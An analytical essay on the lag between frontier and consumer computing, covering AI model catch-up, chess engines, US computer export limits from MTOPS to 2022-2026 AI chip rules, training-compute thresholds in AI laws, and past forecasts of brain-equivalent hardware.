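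Recent cases support the faster rates, at least on some tests. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, passed GPT-4's mid-2023 LM Arena score after a year. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many, although OpenAI has never published the number. According to Osman, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, also with 27 billion parameters, beat the company's 397-billion-parameter model within two or three months. Qwen 3.6's documentation supports this for some coding tests, but the larger model still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Small models can store fewer facts, so the lag is probably longest for work that requires broad knowledge.

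### Access and performance

A short lag does not mean that home users are closing in on the richest developers. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which distinguishes two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including those with the largest budgets, can reach a higher level for the same money.

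Suppose a small developer can afford 1 unit of computing and a large one 1,000, and better algorithms make each unit ten times as effective. The small developer can now do what used to take 10 units, and the large one what used to take 10,000, so the large developer is still ahead by a factor of 1,000. In the lag formula, efficiency raises *g*, which shortens the lag in years, but leaves *R*, the gap on any given day, unchanged.

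Open-weight models trailed the leading models on the ECI by an average of about 7 points in the October 2025 study and 8 in the May 2026 study, even though they had improved a great deal in between. The gap is wider for models that home users can run. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026, it scored 12 points below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the index.

The argument assumes that new methods help everyone equally, which may not be true. Epoch AI points out that some inventions save more computing on larger training runs, which favours developers with more computing power. Distillation favours those with less, since their models can learn from a better one that someone else has already trained. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one.

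Pilz, Heim and Brown also recognise that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Once a model reads handwriting almost perfectly, a developer with 1,000 times the computing power can hardly do better, and only the access effect still matters. Without a ceiling, the largest developers will tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. They conclude that these developers should test for such abilities and share what they find, because others will have them later. A lag of under a year leaves little time to prepare for this.

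### The chess precedent

The same thing happened in chess a generation earlier. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It could examine about 200 million positions per second. In late 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two. It ran on a PC with two Intel processors and examined about 8 million positions per second.

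PCs took nine and a half years to match Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, and did so with a twenty-fifth of its search speed. Phones took about 12 years, if a 2009 tournament in Buenos Aires is a fair test. Pocket Fritz 4 won nine games there and drew one while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, though its opponents were weaker than Kasparov.

Most home computers still search chess positions more slowly than Deep Blue did 29 years ago. Stockfish, the leading free chess program, examines a few tens of millions of positions per second on a fast desktop, well below Deep Blue's 200 million. The comparison is loose because programs count positions differently and Stockfish does more work on each one, but it shows the same split between capability and speed as the AI models do.

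Michael Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated how much of the lag was due to software alone. Hippke limited a modern version of Stockfish to the speed of older computers and compared its playing strength with that of champions. By this estimate, it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486 PC from 1994, so home computers were fast enough three years before Deep Blue's victory but lacked the software.

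Nobody could have written that program in 1994, partly because developing it took so much computing. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having the program play thousands of games against itself on volunteers' computers. A chess player with an old PC benefits from that work without paying for it, just as the owner of a gaming card benefits from a company's training run.

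## Evidence from legal limits on computing power

Since the 1980s, governments have written computing speeds into law to separate supercomputers from ordinary machines. The time between a government setting one of these limits and a consumer chip passing it is one measure of the lag. This lag is usually shorter than the lag for record-holding supercomputers, because the limits were far below the speed of the fastest machines.

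### From the Cray-1 to MTOPS

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. PCs made that impractical, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department began exempting them, including IBM's PC-XT. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes the controls that replaced the old policy. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control a list of the ten or so fastest models. In December 1988 Commerce proposed defining supercomputers by speed instead, with a threshold of 160 megaFLOP/s, the peak speed of the 12-year-old Cray-1. The first PC chip to pass that threshold was probably the 200 MHz Pentium Pro in November 1995, seven years after the proposal.

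In 1991 the two governments settled on a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS are roughly equivalent to megaFLOP/s but also include operations on whole numbers. A 64-bit operation counts as one, and a shorter one counts as 1/3 + *b*/96, where *b* is the number of bits, so a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. The rating is theoretical, like a peak speed, and doesn't account for memory.

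Manufacturers complained almost at once. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee pointed out that the company's workstations now exceeded the limit for supercomputers. The administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would agree only to 1,500.

### How long each limit lasted

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. It let its closest allies buy almost any computer and allowed almost no computer sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Disputes were mostly about the third tier, roughly 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Until August 2000, the limit on computing power was lower for military buyers in these countries than for civilian ones.

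*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives most of the dates below. The last column is an estimate of when a single mass-market chip first exceeded each limit.

| Limit (MTOPS) | Buyers | From | Until | Lasted | Mass-market chip above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 195 | all | June 1991 | February 1994 | 2 years 8 months | about 1995 |
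| 1,500 | all | February 1994 | January 1996 | 1 year 11 months | August 1999 |
| 2,000 | military | January 1996 | January 2000 | 4 years | August 1999 |
| 7,000 | civilian | January 1996 | August 1999 | 3 years 6 months | 2001 to 2004 |
| 12,300 | civilian | August 1999 | February 2000 | 6 months | 2004 or later |
| 6,500 | military | January 2000 | August 2000 | 7 months | about 2001 |
| 20,000 | civilian | February 2000 | August 2000 | 6 months | after 2004 |
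| 28,000 | all | August 2000 | January 2001 | under 5 months | after 2004 |
| 85,000 | all | January 2001 | March 2002 | 1 year 2 months | after 2004 |
| 190,000 | all | March 2002 | April 2006 | 4 years 1 month | after 2004 |

The estimates for 1999 use chip ratings from *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The later estimates are less precise. The fastest mass-market chip was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in August 2000, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 that autumn. By 2004, most new desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

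Only the 2,000 MTOPS limit was still in force when a mass-market chip exceeded it. Officials raised the others before that happened, especially after July 1999, when Clinton asked his advisers for new recommendations every six months (*Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, 1999). Over the next 18 months, officials set five new limits for the third tier, based on what manufacturers said they were about to sell. In August 2000, the industry expected eight-processor computers with 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so officials set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

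From June 1991 to March 2002, the limit rose by a factor of 1.90 a year, almost exactly the TOP500's rate up to 2008. As on the TOP500, part of the growth came from manufacturers putting more processors into each machine. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS, for example, matched the speed of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors.

A consumer chip passed the January 1996 limit of 2,000 MTOPS in about three and a half years, compared with 18 to 30 years for record holders, because the limit was not far above PCs to begin with. GAO's ratings for the Pentium III work out at 2.33 MTOPS per megahertz. If the Pentium Pro, which had a similar core, was close to that, a good PC of early 1996 already had over 400 MTOPS, and the limit was less than five times as high. Reaching 2,000 by August 1999 took growth of about 1.5 times a year, a normal rate for the 1990s. The fastest supercomputer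 of the time, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, ran at 170 gigaFLOP/s, about 85 times the limit.

### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999. According to GAO, its 400 MHz processor had 2,469 MTOPS, while a 700 MHz AMD Athlon had 2,130 and a 733 MHz Pentium III had 1,710. The G4 and the Athlon both exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, but the G4 became the famous case because Apple advertised it. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* quotes Steve Jobs as saying at the launch that the government classified the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to over 50 countries.

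That was an exaggeration. The 2,000 MTOPS limit was for military buyers. The limit for civilian buyers in the same countries was 12,300 by then, so Apple could sell them a G4 without a licence. But it had to notify the Commerce Department of each sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS and wait ten days in case an agency objected, which was nearly as bad as a ban for a mass-market computer. According to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), Apple could not market the G4 in those countries until January 2000, when the threshold rose to 6,500.

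The government did not classify the Power Mac G4 as a weapon, although Apple's advertisements claimed it had. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* explains that the law also covered civilian goods that could help a foreign military, and that Clinton had announced the higher limit before Apple released the computer.

The G4 was over the limit only because the MTOPS formula gives so much weight to 32-bit arithmetic. The chip's vector unit could multiply and add four pairs of 32-bit numbers per clock tick, which is eight operations. The formula counts each as two-thirds of an operation, so at 400 million ticks per second the vector unit alone rated 2,133 MTOPS. In 64-bit arithmetic, the chip could do only two operations per tick, or 0.8 gigaFLOP/s. The Cray-2 of 1985 had a 64-bit peak of 1.95 gigaFLOP/s, close to the 2,000 MTOPS limit. By the government's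 measure, a home computer had matched the Cray-2 after 14 years, but the G4's 64-bit peak speed was still less than half the Cray-2's.

Officials knew the old limits were becoming absurd. *U.S. Relaxes the Limits on Exports of High-Speed Computers* (Sanger, 1999) reports that the Commerce Secretary held up a Sony PlayStation at the White House and warned that the next version would be a restricted export. Lewis Platt, the head of Hewlett-Packard, used the motto "Yesterday's supercomputer is today's laptop" in his lobbying.

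### Which limits the government could enforce

Goodman and colleagues tried to find the right limit, which had to lie between two speeds. The lower bound was the speed below which control was hopeless, because computers were small, easy to upgrade and sold by too many dealers. They assumed that a new model became this hard to control within two years of its introduction. The upper bound was the speed at which important military uses began, since a higher limit would leave some computers capable of those uses uncontrolled.

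In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found one cluster of military uses, mostly research and development, starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another at about 10,000, which included weather forecasting for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles. On these figures, the lower bound would reach the first cluster within about two years and the second by 2000.

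These estimates are much higher than the speed of a PC because the study included servers and workstations with several processors. In October 1999, a server with eight Pentium III Xeons reached 8,983 MTOPS, while a single Xeon of that type reached 1,283.

In 1996 the government set its civilian limit at 7,000 MTOPS, in line with the study, but chose 2,000 for military buyers, well below the study's estimate of what was enforceable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials could not explain the lower figure. GAO also criticised the study for giving no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and for not calculating what controlling them would cost. GAO's inquiries suggested that third-tier countries could not easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions.

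The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that ran the controls, agreed with the study, saying in 1998 that the forecast of widely available computers above 2,000 MTOPS by 1997 had proved correct. Both sides may have been right, since a computer can be hard to buy from a foreign company but easy to get from an American one through a dealer. For example, seventeen IBM computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

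In a second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly hard to identify any use that was very important, within reach of a country of concern, and impossible without a computer whose export the government could control.

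In December 2000, GAO shifted its emphasis, and its report *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it judged machines one at a time. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from freely available computers. Experts at Los Alamos told GAO that running such a cluster was harder than building one, because a buyer without the manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. This was an obstacle for a weapons laboratory, but an export rule could not keep it in place for long.

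GAO still objected when the government raised the limits. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports GAO's 2002 conclusion that the increase to 190,000 MTOPS was not adequately justified. GAO complained that each increase was based on what computers were available, and that nobody had assessed what a foreign military could do with them. The 1998 study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, while the president's report in support of that limit mentioned 22.

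Any fixed speed limit has a similar problem. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray of 958 MTOPS, a speed that ordinary PCs passed in the late 1990s. The design work was no less sensitive after computers that fast became common.

### The 2006 measure

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance in a Federal Register rule, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, so the 32-bit vector unit in a chip like the G4's would no longer count. An exporter calculates it by multiplying each processor's 64-bit peak by 0.9 for a traditional vector processor, such as Cray's, or by 0.3 for any other kind, and adding up the results. The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS (WT).

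The first limit was 0.75 WT. For PC processors and graphics cards, this equals a 64-bit peak of 0.75/0.3, or 2.5 teraFLOP/s. This is about 13 times the old limit if one MTOPS is treated as one megaFLOP/s.

Consumer chips passed the 2,000 MTOPS limit in under four years, but most still haven't passed this one after 20. The Ryzen 9 9950X has a 64-bit peak of 2.2 teraFLOP/s, and the RTX 5090 about 1.6. The Radeon VII of 2019, at 3.4 teraFLOP/s, was probably the first single-chip gaming card above the original limit, after almost 13 years. By then the limit had risen several times, and by 2023 it had reached 70 WT, or 233 teraFLOP/s for ordinary processors, an average increase of 31% a year. The rule, which is based on 64-bit speed, therefore no longer affects home computers.

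### AI chips since 2022

AI work uses numbers with few bits, so the 2006 measure could not restrict it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department added a separate control on chips exported to China. The rule used a score equal to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

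Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from May 2020, was just over both thresholds. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is 312 × 16, or 4,992. A chip normally does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the number of bits stops manufacturers from changing the rating by quoting a different format. The MTOPS formula also gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, but it counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one, while the new formula counts it as a quarter.

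The RTX 4090 went on sale on October 12, 2022, five days after the announcement. Nvidia's documents list its speed as 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of 5,285, above the government's limit. A gaming card had matched the A100's arithmetic speed in less than two and a half years. China could still buy the card because gaming cards have no fast links to other chips.

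Nvidia used the same gap to sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 data-centre chips with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links, so a rating of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre, to stop companies from selling many smaller chips in place of one large one. Gaming chips below 4,800 were exempt from that second test. The RTX 4090 was 10% over the limit, so it now needed permission for sale in China.

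Nvidia then designed slower cards for the Chinese market. The ratings below follow from its published speeds, without the extra credit for sparsity.

| Chip | Kind | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (2020) | data centre | 4,992 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | gaming | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090 D (December 2023) | gaming, for China | 4,707 |
| H20 (2024) | data centre, for China | 2,368 |
| H200 (2024) | data centre | 15,832 |
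| RTX 5090 (January 2025) | gaming | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D (January 2025) | gaming, for China | 4,750 |

The RTX 4090 D has 11% fewer arithmetic units than the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 D has as many as the RTX 5090 and is about as fast in games, but Nvidia restricted its AI speed. In August 2025, Nvidia released another version with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth.

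In 1999 the government raised the limit to let an ordinary computer through, but this time the manufacturer slowed the product down. A lag measured by what shops in China may sell therefore depends on policy. The RTX 4090 D was only slightly slower at arithmetic than the version sold elsewhere, but the RTX 5090 D has 29% less AI speed, equivalent to a little over a year of progress at 33% a year.

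The policy on data-centre chips has changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government required a licence even for the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, but it allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to match. Chips with a rating below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal, subject to conditions on volume, testing and the buyer.

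An RTX 5090 has about a third of the 21,000 rating set in the rule. If gaming cards get 33% faster each year, one will pass 21,000 around 2029, three years after the rule. Consumer hardware soon catches up with limits set at the level of a single data-centre chip. Most of a supercomputer's lead comes from its number of chips, which limits on individual chips don't take into account.

### Limits on training compute

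Recent AI laws set thresholds for the total arithmetic used to train a model. Developers may still train models above the threshold, but they take on duties such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

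Only the largest developers had reached these levels when legislators chose them. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was one of the first models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The speed of a single RTX 5090 shows how far a home computer is from the same total. Nvidia's white paper on the RTX 50 series gives a 16-bit speed of 209.5 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, when the chip adds up its results in 32-bit numbers. Training usually uses 32-bit sums because small errors would otherwise build up. (With 16-bit sums the card is twice as fast, and Nvidia's advertised "AI TOPS" are 16 times the 209.5 figure because they count 4-bit operations and sparsity.) In practice a card reaches perhaps 40% of its peak speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% when training Llama 3.1 405B on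 thousands of data-centre chips.

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so in one year the card does

2 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 40,000 years. To finish in one year, a card would have to be 40,000 times as fast, which would take 15.3 doublings in speed.

| Training compute | Time on one RTX 5090 | Doublings needed for a one-year run | Wait if speed doubles every 2 years | Wait if it doubles every 2.5 years |
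| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4,000 years | 12.0 | 24 years | 30 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 40,000 years | 15.3 | 31 years | 38 years |

If we count from the card's release in January 2025, a single gaming card could first complete a training run of 10^26 operations within a year sometime between 2055 and 2063. Grok 3, one of the first models of that size, came out a month after the card, so the projected lag for these models is also about 30 to 38 years. This is longer than the usual estimate of one to two decades but similar to the 30-year lags for supercomputers that used thousands of chips.

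If speed doubles every two years, starting the job after 27 or 28 years and running it for nearly three would finish it about a year sooner than waiting for a card that can do it in one year. Using ten cards instead of one would save seven to eight years, but slower progress would add far more time. Speed per dollar grew 15% a year between AMD's HD 4850 and the RTX 5090, and at that rate the wait for a card that can do the job in one year is 76 years.

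Memory may delay the date further. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of training compute gives the best results with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with *N* parameters then takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², FLOP. Setting this equal to 10^26 gives about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Training commonly needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself and the values used to adjust it, so the model would need about 15 terabytes, the combined memory of more than 450 RTX 5090s.

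The memory on Nvidia's best gaming card grew from 6 gigabytes in 2013 to 32 in 2025, or 15% a year. At that rate, a card with 15 terabytes is 44 years away. An owner could keep part of the data on slower storage, which would slow training, or train a smaller model on more text. But a model small enough to train in 32 gigabytes, with two billion parameters, would have to be trained on about 8 quadrillion tokens to use 10^26 FLOP, hundreds of times as many as developers use now.

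An earlier American limit applied to machines instead of training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 FLOP/s or more. One RTX 5090 has about 1/500,000 of that speed, so a gaming card would reach the threshold in 38 to 47 years. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Rented and pooled computers

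Few developers own all the machines they train on, so the date when a single gaming card can reach a legal limit may not matter much. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on one chip. Renting at $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million, and 10,000 chips would finish it in less than ten months. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million. Thousands of companies could afford that today, more than 20 years before a single gaming card could do the same run.

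Renting 10,000 chips does leave a record, however, because the cloud company knows who is paying. There is no such record of what the owner of a gaming card does with it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The laws on training compute also apply to a model's developer even if the developer rents the chips. The export controls are easier to avoid by renting, because they mainly restrict where chips go, and a company in one country can often rent chips that stay in another.

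Pooling consumer graphics cards is the modern form of the clusters that worried GAO. About 40,000 RTX 5090s, which would amount to a supercomputer if housed in one building, could do 10^26 FLOP in a year. They would cost $79 million at the launch price and draw 23 megawatts at full power, roughly half of LineShine's power draw.

Volunteers could instead connect cards in their homes. In spring 2020 Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, passed one exaFLOP/s before any machine on the TOP500 did. Its work splits into pieces that computers can process almost independently. Training is much harder to split because the computers normally have to combine their corrections to the model after each step. For a model with 900 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means sending 1.8 terabytes, which takes 40 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

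Newer methods let each site do many training steps on its own before sharing compressed results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on data-centre chips spread over three continents. Training on one trillion tokens of text took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/1,700 of the American threshold. Pooling over the internet therefore works, but in 2024 it was far below the scale that these laws cover. The run also used much better chips and connections than most homes have.

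### Better training methods

A more serious objection is that the thresholds apply to the compute used in training, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If better training methods cut it to between a third and a sixth each year, as the estimates for AI models suggest, and cards double in speed every 2 to 2.5 years, combined progress is a factor of four to eight a year. A single card could then match the result of a 10^26 FLOP training run from 2025 in a one-year run after five to eight years, instead of 31 to 38. This estimate is optimistic, because the efficiency gains may not carry over to a small model trained on one machine. But the model's training compute would be far below the legal threshold, even if the model were as capable as those the law was meant to cover.

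Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds were likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute, unlike test scores, before the run starts, and the first models to reach new abilities will probably still be the ones trained with the most compute. Regulators can then use tests to decide which models above the threshold need closer attention.

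The laws partly allow for this. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. The difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Export officials in the 1990s could keep raising their limits as computers improved, because they did not want to restrict common machines. Legislators would also raise the threshold if they wanted to keep covering the newest models without burdening smaller developers. Those worried about a particular dangerous ability would have to lower it, and within a decade it could fall to amounts of computing that people have at home.

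## Forecasts that relied on the lag, and how they turned out

Since the 1980s, several writers have forecast when computers would match the human brain. They estimated how many operations per second the brain does, then extrapolated to find when a supercomputer would reach that speed and when a cheap machine would. The gap between the two dates is a forecast of the lag, and enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts.

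### The forecasts

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 PC to reach it by 2030. The 20-year gap matches Moore's law, since computing power per dollar grows about 10,000-fold in 20 years if it doubles every 18 months. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled the price of the cheaper machine as $10,000.

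*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised the estimate to 10^14. The largest supercomputers were then within a factor of a hundred of that speed. Moravec expected supercomputers to exceed it around 2008 and $1,000 machines to reach it in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected supercomputers to reach it early in the 2010s and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2025, or by around 2020 with shortcuts such as special-purpose chips. Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), a summary of a Forbes interview, includes only the 2020 date.

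*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates when a computer could simulate an individual brain at several levels of detail, three of which are in the table. Simulating a brain in detail is harder than matching its abilities.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Supercomputer | Cheap machine | Implied lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | before 2010 | by 2030 | about 20 years |
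| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | about 2008 | 2020s | 12 to 21 years |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | early 2010s | 2020 to 2025 | about 8 to 13 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 | 15 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 23 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, parts of neurons | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 35 years |

Sandberg and Bostrom's lags get longer because they assumed that supercomputers become ten times as fast every 3.7 years, while ordinary computers take 6.4 years to give ten times the speed per dollar. Their "cheap machine" is $1 million worth of ordinary computers. By their trend, a single $1,000 PC would reach 10^15 about 19 years later, in 2042.

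The supercomputer dates are also listed under a $1 million heading, but they match Sandberg and Bostrom's formula only if the calculation starts from Roadrunner, which they price at about $100 million. For a $1 million machine, the formula gives 10^18 in about 2026 instead of 2019.

### Estimating the brain's speed

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions per second. His 1988 figure was ten times lower because he had scaled up by the number of neurons. He switched to volume because neurons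 in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by scaling up from the retina, a model of hearing and a simulation of part of the cerebellum. These gave 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, and he used 10^16 to be cautious.

Other researchers count the brain's parts. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 connections that carry 100 signals a second, and counted each signal as 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. Sandberg and Bostrom use the same approach with more detail. For their single-neuron level, they list 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 steps a second. These multiply to 10^19, but their table gives 10^18, which may be a slip.

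The most thorough review is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- Counting signals between neurons and the arithmetic each one needs gives roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Scaling up from a part of the brain that programs can imitate, as Moravec did, gives less reliable figures, because the retina may not be typical of the brain.
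- Energy sets an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.
- The last method starts from how fast the brain moves information around. Carlsmith did not check such estimates, but AI Impacts (2015) used one to get about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, assuming that the brain balances communication and arithmetic as computers do.

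Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus. The earlier estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed range from 10^12 to 10^28. The highest is based on the assumption that the brain computes with tiny protein structures inside its cells.

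If consumer speed grows by 33% a year, each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the date when a cheap machine matches it by eight years. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore spreads that date over 32 years. Nobody knows which forecast used the right brain estimate, but we can check when computers reached each speed.

### The supercomputer dates

| Speed | Forecast date | First reached on Linpack | Result |
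| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | before 2010 (Moravec) | June 2002, Earth Simulator | over 7 years early |
| 10^14 | about 2008 (Moravec) | June 2005, BlueGene/L | 3 years early |
| 10^16 | early 2010s (Kurzweil) | November 2011, K computer | on time |
| 10^18 | 2019 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | June 2022, Frontier | 3 years late |
| 10^22 | 2033 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | not by November 2026 | far behind |

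The Earth Simulator cost far more than the $10 million in Moravec's forecast, so a better test is Virginia Tech's cluster of Macs, which reached 10.28 teraFLOP/s in November 2003 for about half of that $10 million. The forecast was still correct, six years before its deadline. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 date for 10^15 FLOP/s is not in the table because Roadrunner had already reached that speed when they wrote.

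The number format makes little difference for the first three speeds, since supercomputers of the time were at most about twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, but it does matter for 10^18 FLOP/s. Summit, an American supercomputer of June 2018, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. At Carlsmith's rounded figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, its 16-bit peak was nearly 3 × 10^18. Fugaku reached a 32-bit peak of about 10^18 in 2020. Supercomputers therefore reached 10^18 a year before the forecast date of 2019 in 16-bit, a year after it in 32-bit and three years after it in 64-bit.

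The 2033 date will almost certainly be wrong if speed is measured in 64-bit arithmetic. A machine 4,500 times as fast as LineShine would have to be built within seven years, which would require speeds to grow 3.3-fold every year. In 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^22 operations per second would take 2.5 million of Nvidia's Rubin chips. An AI company might own that many by 2033, though probably not in one machine.

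### The consumer dates

**Moravec's 10^13 by 2030.** In 32-bit arithmetic, Moravec's 1988 forecast came true ten years early. Sony's PlayStation 5, which went on sale in November 2020 for $499, has 2,304 arithmetic units running at up to 2.23 gigahertz, for a peak of 10.28 teraFLOP/s, the same figure as the Virginia Tech cluster's Linpack score. In 64-bit arithmetic, the forecast looks close. The Ryzen 9 9950X of 2024 has a peak of 2.2 teraFLOP/s, and if desktop processors keep getting 27% faster each year, one will reach 10 teraFLOP/s around the end of 2030. A PC with that chip would cost more than $1,000, but $1,000 in 1988 is worth more than $2,700 today.

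Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second (100 teraFLOP/s) in the 2020s. Whether that came true depends on the numerical precision. In 16-bit, it came true at the start of the decade, when Nvidia released the RTX 3080 gaming card in September 2020 with a peak of 119 teraFLOP/s for $699. In 32-bit, the RTX 5090 passed 100 teraFLOP/s in January 2025. It costs $1,999, roughly what $1,000 was worth in 1998, but that doesn't include the rest of the PC. In 64-bit, the Ryzen 9 9950X desktop chip reaches about a fiftieth of the forecast speed. If desktop chips get 27% faster each year, they will reach it in about 2040.

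**Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 calculations per second by 2020 or 2025** failed in every number format. The RTX 5090 reaches about a hundredth of that speed in 32-bit, a twelfth in 8-bit and a sixth in 4-bit, at twice the forecast price. Kurzweil's lower estimates allow a target of 10^14, which his growth rate would have reached in about 2019. That date would have been close for 16-bit but six years too early for 32-bit.

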